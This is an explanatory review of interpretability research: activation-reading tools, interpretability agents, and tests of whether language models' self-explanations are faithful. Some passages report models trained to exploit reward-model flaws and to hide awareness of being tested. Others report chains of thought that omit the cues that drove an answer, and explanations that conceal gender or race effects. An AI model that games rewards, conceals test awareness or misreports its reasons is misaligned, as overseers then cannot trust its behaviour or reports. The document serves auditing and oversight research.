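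People also label the features. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started with labels a program suggested, but generally found human labels more reliable. They then grouped features with similar roles by hand, because no automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still derived the final mechanism from the graph. However, newer systems that describe activations in words can do some of the labelling.

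Finally, somebody has to judge when the account is complete. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but experiments take further time. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Checking an account of training can take much longer. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 graphics-processor hours to test its attributions by retraining.

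Measures of completeness don't remove the need for judgement. If a graph accounts for 80% of the bank network's decision, the missing 20% may be irrelevant to the customer, or it may include the effect of her postcode.

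## Using AI to read and test a network's internal states

Tracing how a model added 36 and 59 required people to choose the prompts, label the features and decide when the explanation was good enough. Language models can now do parts of this work. Some turn activations into ordinary sentences, while others plan experiments on a network, run them and revise their hypotheses.

### From an activation to text and back

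It is difficult to train a model to describe activations, because nobody knows the correct descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present the solution they developed at Anthropic, which is to check whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses three copies of the same language model:

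1. The target model, which the researchers leave unchanged, processes a text. They save its activation at one word, in a layer somewhat past the middle.
2. The verbaliser receives a prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one word. It writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor receives only these paragraphs and computes an activation from them.
4. A program compares the rebuilt activation with the original.

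If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, the error is ‖h − ĥ‖², the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the errors further. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

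If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

Without initial training, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and write what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these summaries, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbaliser thus starts by imitating another model's guesses about what happens inside a network, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

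### What the training rewards

The reconstructor never sees the original text, so a description can succeed only if it distinguishes the activation from others. The verbaliser often can't copy out the whole input, because many inputs exceed the description's length limit. During training, descriptions for three Claude models became more informative on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On a classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

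The two models could also have developed a private code that only looked like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not that the text is true. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. A false detail like this can still improve the reconstruction because it indicates the right subject.

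Conversely, a true statement may earn no reward. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show this with activations of length 1, for which the smallest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average of the four directions is zero, so the error is 2. A description that correctly places the activation on the east–west line rules out half of the possibilities, but east and west also average to zero, so the error is still 2.

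Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, which it cleans up using the description. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, a description that rules out north becomes useful. On three open models, this method kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. It still rewards descriptions for helping to predict the activation, whether or not they are true, so it only reduces the problem.

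### Editing a description to change behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the things a description mentions affect the model's behavior. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of this line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the scaled difference between them to the model's own activation. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. It may also simply have made the model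 more likely to write the words the researchers had inserted.

Another experiment avoided that problem. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and added the resulting difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. Since the edit added no request for odd numbers, this is better evidence that the description captured something that influenced the choice. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment apparently could not be repeated through the public version of the model.

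Both experiments support only the part of the description that the researchers edited. Other sentences in it may still be wrong.

### What NLAs found in audits

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. These examples explain why the model switched languages, but the NLA descriptions only showed that the model was representing Russian. People had to form the hypothesis about training and test it.

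A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores its answers. For example, it put chocolate into recipes because it had learned from invented documents that scoring programs rate those recipes higher. An AI auditor had to find the common motive behind dozens of these habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

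The NLA in this test was a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented documents. Its descriptions may have drawn on those traces as well as on the activations. Such descriptions would still help an auditor, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the descriptions come from the activations alone.

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The NLAs' descriptions indicated such a suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The rate rose when researchers pushed the model's activations towards awareness of being tested, and tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic.

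These comparisons make it likely that the NLA detects something related to the suspicion. They do not show that the model suspected a test on 26% of the problems, because the researchers counted a problem if even one of 50 descriptions indicated suspicion. A different number of descriptions would have given a different percentage. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model stated it openly.

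### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser's output contained many false statements about the input, such as quotations that did not appear in it. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring words. On average, deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. The researchers also warn that the verbaliser could infer things that the activation does not contain.

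Lek and colleagues checked the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. Between 76% and 93% of the statements in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the input. For example, one input gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Even so, a separate model that saw only the descriptions could pick out the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs, unsupported statements became more common as reconstruction improved.

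Their measure is strict and counts everything that the input does not support, so "The model is planning to rhyme with rabbit" would count as unsupported even if it were true. The invented names, however, are plain errors. Readers can check such errors against the text, but they cannot check a statement about the model's plans that way. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. It also proposes training the model being explained so that its activations are easier to decode.

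NLAs also take a lot of computation because they generate hundreds of words for each activation, so running them on every word of a long conversation is impractical.

### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA describes whatever its training has made it likely to mention, which may not be what the analyst wants to know. LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to answer specific questions about activations. For example, the researchers save a model's activations during a conversation in which they have told it to talk like a pirate. They then train a second model to answer "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations. They know the correct answer because they wrote the instruction.

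Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task in which the model receives the activations for some words and predicts the words before or after them. They call the resulting models activation oracles.

One test of activation oracles used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The activation oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The test is demanding because the secret word appears nowhere in the prompt.

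An activation oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence, and the question can suggest a plausible one. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, recommend asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When the researchers kept only answers that at least eight of ten attempts agreed on, 94.3% were correct, but only about a fifth of the cases remained.

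A negative answer is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words. An oracle may therefore answer "no" even when the concept is present.

### Passing the test without looking inside

The main criticism of these tools is that they can do well on some tests without using anything from inside the network. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a task in which, for instance, one model reads about the United States and a second has to name the currency from the first one's activations. A reader trained on LatentQA was right 64% of the time for a Llama model, but the Llama model itself was right just as often when given only the original text. For a Ministral model, the text alone gave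 better results, 68% compared with 61%.

Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the input text from the activations. Answers based on the recovered text were about as accurate as the reader's on most of the tasks. A reader could therefore do well on these tasks by inferring the text and answering from general knowledge. That would show that the activations preserve the input, which the analyst already has.

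To tell the two models' knowledge apart, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and trained one or both models on these facts.

| Model that had learned the invented facts | Accuracy of the LatentQA reader |
|---|---|
| Only the model under study | 0% |
| Both models | 15–33%, depending on the attribute |
| Only the reader | 12–45%, depending on the attribute |

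The last row is the most damaging because the model under study did not contain the facts, so a faithful reader should have found nothing. Some of the accuracy in the last two rows may be luck, because the researchers limited each attribute to at most ten possible answers when they trained the reader on the facts. But the reader clearly also answered from what it had learned in training.

Activation oracles do better on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented biographies, then prompted the models with only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". Oracles that had never seen the biographies read the models' activations and tried to name attributes such as her favourite food. They were right about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, while untrained readers of the open models were right about 5% of the time. The oracles therefore extracted some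 information from the activations, although most of their answers were wrong.

Researchers have proposed further controls. Every test can include a model that sees only the text, so that only the reader's improvement over that model counts. Li and colleagues suggest using questions that the reader and the model under study would answer differently. If the reader's answer changes when it receives the studied model's activations, it is probably using them. Bauer and colleagues wrote questions about reasoning that a model had not yet written down, and chose those that were hard to answer from the earlier text.

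A reader also usually works best on activations from a copy of itself. When Li and colleagues tested readers on a Llama model's activations, a Llama reader answered the currency question with 79% accuracy, while a Ministral reader scored zero. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes such differences to architecture. A model's own activations are already in a form it can process, while another model's need translating, so the advantage is not evidence of introspection.

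### Agents that run their own experiments

A description of an activation is a hypothesis, and some AI systems can test hypotheses as well as write them. An early example is MAIA, an agent that Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024 for networks that process images. *AnyBottle*, which still used MAIA in October 2026, shows that the agent can retrieve the pictures that most strongly activate a unit in a network, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and measure how the unit responds.

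Suppose a unit responds strongly to photographs of dogs on beaches. The agent might guess that the unit detects dogs, then test this by generating an image of a dog in a kitchen and another of a beach without a dog. If the unit responds only to the beach, the agent revises its guess and perhaps tries a desert to find out whether sand is enough. In *AnyBottle*, the agent has to settle on a description after 25 rounds.

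*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, SAIA, which can write code with fewer restrictions and reuse results from earlier experiments. It looks for the visual attributes that a model relies on. Identifying these attributes comes closer to explaining why the model behaves as it does than labeling a single unit does.

Similar agents now study language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes one that writes 12 sentences expected to activate a feature and 12 similar ones expected not to. It measures the responses, scores its hypothesis on seven criteria and revises the weakest points. An ordinary one-step label linked one feature to technology and troubleshooting. After revising its hypothesis, the agent found that the feature responded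 to informal French in texts on those topics.

A revised description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem, because the agent could produce up to four revisions. If four revisions and the original were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The informal French example is better evidence that the experiments can correct a label.

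In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the harder job of working out what individual parts of several language models do. Human experts had already identified these parts as the ones that carry out particular tasks. In one task, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test whether a part responded only to giving, the agent tried a sentence in which Sarah talks to Michael. In each round, the agent interpreted the results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds per part.

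The agent's explanations were competitive with those of the experts on six tasks. But the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, did no better overall than Opus 4.1 did when it was given a fixed set of results and answered once. Opus 4.1 also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published studies, and it could guess other answers from superficial clues. Agreement with the experts therefore does not show that the agent learned anything from its experiments.

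The experts' answers were not always reliable either. The experts had described one part as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The researchers propose testing whether parts that supposedly do the same job are interchangeable, which does not depend on expert answers.

### What was represented, and why the model acted

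NLAs and activation oracles mostly reveal what a model represented at a given point. Like probes, they can detect content that does not affect what the model does next, so finding out why the model acted as it did still requires an intervention such as the rabbit edit.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Would this change your answer?*. They gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Letting the predictor also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a list of active features did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter the behaviour.

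The tools may still suggest hypotheses worth testing, but Karvonen and colleagues found that this benefit can also be small. They took four causes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had identified with NLAs and gave older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. The models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, though deciding which guess is correct is harder.

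Researchers built CHIVE, an agent that explains unexpected behaviour by editing prompts. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B wrote that the function `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1. The parameter names had led the model to misstate the range. The experiment supports a contrastive why-explanation, but it does not show what happened inside the network or why training produced the habit.

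An investigation costs about one to two dollars, and a second AI judge checks whether the experiments support the conclusion. Karvonen and colleagues spent most of their manual effort deciding what counts as behaviour worth explaining, because the agent picked uninteresting cases when given only written criteria. They rely only on the measured results of the edits, not on the agent's written explanations, many of which are likely to be partly wrong or to miss important causes.

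Editing the prompt works less well when the suspected cause of a behavior is a belief the model never states, such as that it is being tested. A more realistic prompt may remove the suspicion, but it also changes other things that could affect the model's behavior. Tools that read activations would be most useful in these cases, but this is also where their accuracy is hardest to check.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a case in which the answer is known. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B to add § to its answers whenever it recognises a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. The model relied on fairly obvious clues. With a system prompt that reminded it of its assigned identity, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to 5% on HarmBench, a set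 of harmful requests.

The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations the model had computed before writing it. They used ten probes, an activation oracle and the Jacobian Lens, a method that translates activations into likely words. None predicted the sign reliably. The researchers had prepared these tools on the original model to keep the tools from learning what the sign meant, which may have put the tools at a disadvantage. The researchers did not test an NLA.

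## Asking a language model for its reasons

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer, without needing access to its activations or a second model to read them. The reply is in ordinary words, and they can ask follow-up questions. To test whether this self-explanation is faithful, researchers compare it with what the model does when they change something.

### How a model produces a self-explanation

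A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It writes explanations the same way it writes any other answer. It has no separate procedure for looking up causes, such as MYCIN's search of its history tree.

The explanation can come after the decision or before it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as follows, where x is the question, y the answer and z the explanation:

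Answer first: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

Explanation first: z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

The sign ~ means that the model draws its words from the probabilities on the right, which depend on everything after the vertical bar.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on credit limits, and the model writes "Refuse, because she has used 92% of her limit." The model wrote "Refuse" before the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the refusal. If the model instead writes out its reasoning about her balance before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought, that reasoning can influence the decision because the model predicts its answer partly from it. But the reasoning may also make no difference, because the model might have refused her whatever it had written.

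There is reason to expect a model's explanation of its decision to reflect how it made the decision. The same weights compute both from the same application, so if a high balance strongly affects the decision, it may well affect the explanation too. As the model writes, it can also attend to activations it computed at earlier words.

On the other hand, the model learned to explain from texts in which people explain things, so its explanation is likely to include a common reason for refusing credit whether or not that reason affected the decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly described carrying a 1 when it had not done so. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that models tend to agree with their users, which makes their explanations more convincing but not more faithful. They also note that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so the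 decision a model explains may not be the one it would have made if it had not been asked to explain.

### Hidden cues and chains of thought

Miles Turpin and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence of unfaithful reasoning in 2023. They added cues to prompts to push models towards a particular answer, for example by making (A) the correct option in every worked example. The models often followed the cue, but their chains of thought gave other reasons for the answer and did not mention the cue. The researchers knew the cue had influenced the models because they answered differently without it.

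Tamera Lanham and colleagues instead corrupted a model's written chain of thought and checked whether its answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, it probably did not depend on the part they corrupted.

Cue tests have since become less informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that these tests work only if the cue misleads the model, which happens less and less often. When a model ignores the cue, the test reveals nothing about the model's actual reasons. The paper also quotes Anthropic's autumn 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful.

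Other researchers have questioned what these tests measure. Sun reports a 2026 objection that a chain of thought may omit a cue because the model can write only a limited amount, which would make the chain incomplete but not false. A 2025 method makes a model unlearn the knowledge in one reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. Later work found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text could also change the scores substantially.

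Sun and colleagues therefore checked the measures of faithfulness themselves. They trained models to do better on one measure and found that scores on the others often didn't improve. A low score on one measure is therefore evidence of a particular failure, such as omitting a cue, but doesn't show that chains of thought are unfaithful in general.

### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

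Mayne, Kang and colleagues started from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test has five steps:

1. A language model answers a question with two possible answers, such as whether an employee is likely to leave her job soon, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers select a similar case from the same dataset.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first model's answer to the original one. It predicts how the first model will answer the new case.
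4. The predictor tries again, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The first model answers the new case, and a program checks both predictions.

The study used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing, and the cases in each of their pairs differ in at most two features. The seventh consists of traffic dilemmas for self-driving cars. Earlier tests often inserted random words or changed one feature without regard to the others. One such method produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause after the age of 40. The study avoided such impossible cases in the six datasets by using real records.

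The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families in January 2026, and averaged the results over five predictors. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the predictors' possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean that every prediction is correct with the explanations, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations make the predictions less accurate.

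All 18 models scored above zero, from 11% to almost 37%. The table shows the scores of five models and the share of their explanations after which all five predictors answered wrongly.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
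| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

In the Qwen 3 family, the gain rose with every increase in model size, from 11% for the smallest model to 36% for the largest, but the commercial models showed no such trend. Giving two of the commercial models more time to reason made little or no difference. For the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user was more helpful than the chain of thought, which was over five times as long on average. This may be because the models were prompted to give the most important factors in the explanation, whereas a predictor has to find them in a chain of thought.

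### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation might help a predictor without revealing anything about the model. Without explanations, the predictors too often expected the answer to change when it stayed the same. Explanations roughly halved this error for three of the five predictors, but perhaps any sensible argument for the original answer would have reduced it.

The researchers tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG in all five families. This is evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can explain itself better than an outside observer who sees the same behaviour. The Gemma 3 models also showed this advantage, although they do not write hidden reasoning before they answer, so the advantage can't come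 only from rereading such reasoning.

One example shows how a model's own explanation can be more useful than another model's for predicting its answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee in a low-paid, entry-level sales job would soon leave. In its explanation, GPT-5.2 gave most weight to how recently she had started, while Sonnet 4.5 emphasized that her pay and position were low for her age and education. In a new case, the employee had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's answer right when they had its own explanation and wrong when they had the other's.

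Such cases are not typical, however. Explanations from other models achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain from a model's own. Another capable model, given the case and the answer, could therefore work out most of what made an explanation useful. The explanations could still be true, since models with similar training may well weigh the same facts in similar ways. But the total gain greatly overstates how much a model's explanations reveal about that model in particular.

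### When explanations mislead

Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong when given it. Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, with the highest rates in the smallest models. This is an imperfect measure of how many explanations are unfaithful, because the predictors may sometimes have made the same mistake without the explanation.

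In one traffic dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that both options killed four people and that a car should generally stay on its path rather than swerve into pedestrians. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. By that reasoning, GPT-5.2 should have continued again, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal. Both models spared the women each time, and neither gave gender as a reason.

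An omission can be just as misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000 a year, and cited her occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed her to a divorced black woman in the same job, it predicted that she earned less. Its first explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both features changed at once, the reversal doesn't show which of them affected the prediction.

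The overall pattern does not suggest that models hide social bias, though these examples do. Cases with highly misleading income predictions were no more likely than others to differ in race, sex or age, but they were more likely to differ in education or occupation, which are plainly relevant to income. Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing their use of relevant factors.

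Explanations of moral choices were the least useful. The average gain was 43% for diabetes but 6% for the traffic dilemmas, where some models had negative gains. Gemma 3 12B's was −30%, so someone predicting its moral choices would have been more accurate without its explanations. A good average on medical or financial questions therefore doesn't justify trusting a model's account of a moral judgement.

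### Supplying the fact that was missing

Another way to test an explanation is to remove the reason it gives. Language models, like people, often explain rejecting an option by naming something it lacks. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, supplied the missing fact and asked again.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, had to choose from six films, each with a short profile, to answer a question about which film's director had died later. The reason it gave for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a false statement that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season, the model kept its original choice.

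The whole experiment had about 380 items, with three small models and four options. In 25 items, only the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected option, and in 7, only the irrelevant sentence did. This difference is unlikely to be chance, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the other items, over 90% of the total, the missing fact made no more difference than the irrelevant sentence.

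The effect did not replicate in three other models, where the counts were 10 and 6, though that test may have been too small to detect it. With six options, the original models switched in 32 items only after the missing fact and in 15 only after the irrelevant sentence, a difference that was not significant after correction. In the clearest result, also with six options, an irrelevant sentence attracted the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than to one the model had never mentioned. The option a model says it rejected may be its second choice, and so the one it most easily switches to, whatever sentence is added.

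The stated reason may have been genuine even if the choice stays the same, because a film can lack two things, and supplying one leaves the other as a reason to reject it. The evidence against the stated reason is stronger in about 32% of the cases in which a model named a specific missing fact, because the fact was already in the profile. Its absence can't have been the reason, although the model may have overlooked it.

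### Changing only the wording around a task

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested what models report about their own state. The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and made a new demand each time. With every action, they rated their strain from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool described as resetting their processing to a neutral baseline. The tool had no effect on the impossible task.

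Szeider argues that a faithful rating should stay the same when only the wording around the task changes. Yet ratings from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 fell by an average of 1.17 points after the models used the tool. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect on every model. Szeider then told the models to rate only their progress and to ignore language about strain or baselines. Gemini and Grok still reported relief, Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to give a clear result.

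The models may have written what fitted the description. But Szeider acknowledges that the description may also have changed something inside them, which they then reported correctly, just as a patient who takes a sugar pill can correctly report feeling less pain. Either way, a developer can't use the ratings to judge how well the task is going. The models were not asked for reasons behind a decision, so the experiment does not show that such reasons are equally easy to shift.

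### Asking what would have changed the answer

A refused customer wants to know what would have led to approval, and can ask a language model for this counterfactual directly. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that the changes models suggested were either larger than necessary or would not have changed the decision.

The researchers used problems small enough to test every possible case. In one, seven models used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. Each model judged all 1,920 possible combinations, so the researchers knew exactly where its answer flipped. They then asked each model to change a case so that it would have given the opposite answer, and checked the changed case in a new conversation.

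When the models could make any change, their counterfactuals nearly always produced the intended prediction, but the changes were much larger than necessary. Asked to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) 46% of the time. That answer is correct, but it reveals almost nothing about how large a house must be for o3 to predict a price above $1.5 million.

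The researchers next asked for the smallest change that would reverse the answer. On the income problem, the average share of counterfactuals that reversed it fell from 97% to 36%, because most of the changes were now too small. No model found the smallest sufficient change in more than 32% of cases on any of the three problems.

In a separate test, o3 compared distances perfectly, so the models did not fail because they lacked that ability. The researchers also read 30 chains of thought by a version of DeepSeek-R1. It considered several changes and calculated their sizes, but never checked whether they would change its own answer. It wrote as if some other system had made the decision. When the researchers told it to predict its own answers, the share of successful counterfactuals rose only from 21% to 23%.

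Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging result in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten Llama and Qwen models, with 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own classification of it. The models had classified film reviews as positive or negative, and pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other. The share of edits that changed the classification rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

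Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. To turn a negative review into a positive one, a model can replace "terrible" with "great". Nearly any reader would then judge the review positive, so the model needs skill with language but hardly any knowledge of itself. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, but they did not know the smallest edit that would have worked. In the income problem, the smallest sufficient change depends on the point at which this particular model's prediction changes.

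Kalyvas and colleagues also found that when they had a model name its key reasons before editing, the edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages people had marked as important, but the edits changed the model's answer less often. A prompt can therefore make an explanation look more reasonable to people while making it less faithful.

### Why the results differ

The tests require a model to know different things. Suppose the model refuses the bank customer's request "because her balance is too high", and would approve it at a balance of 70%.

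| Test | What the researchers do | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting related answers | They give an observer the explanation and a similar application. | A high balance counts against a customer. |
| Own counterfactual | They ask for the smallest change that would lead to approval, and try it. | The answer flips at 70%. |
| Missing fact | They supply whatever the model said was missing. | Nothing else would have led to a refusal. |
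| Semantic invariance | They change wording that has no bearing on the application. | Its report depends only on the application. |

The explanation "Her balance is too high" would help an observer predict that the model will approve someone with a balance of 40%. The same model might wrongly claim that a balance of 80% would be low enough for approval, and so fail the counterfactual test. If its explanation also included her lack of proof of savings, supplying the proof might change nothing, because the balance alone was enough for a refusal. The encouraging and discouraging results therefore both fit the view that models can often name factors that matter to their decisions but are poor at stating how much each one matters and what would reverse the outcome.

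A model's explanation of its own behavior is more useful for some purposes than for others. An auditor can start by investigating the factors a model names, as long as she also tests factors it leaves out. A customer deciding how much debt to repay should not rely on a figure from the model unless someone has rerun the decision with that figure.

### Random variation between runs

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that many of these tests are unsuitable for language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and even removing a comma can change the answer. A mismatch between an explanation and a later answer may therefore be noise.

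Researchers checked in several ways whether randomness in the models' answers explained the failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues had two models answer the new cases repeatedly, and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always chose each model's most frequent answer. For Qwen3-32B, the ideal score was 78% and the actual score was 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, the scores were 91% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounted for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. In the income problem, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B the question in 50 different wordings, and 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time. Rastogi made the models always pick the most probable word, and none of their 1,264 choices changed when the text stayed the same.

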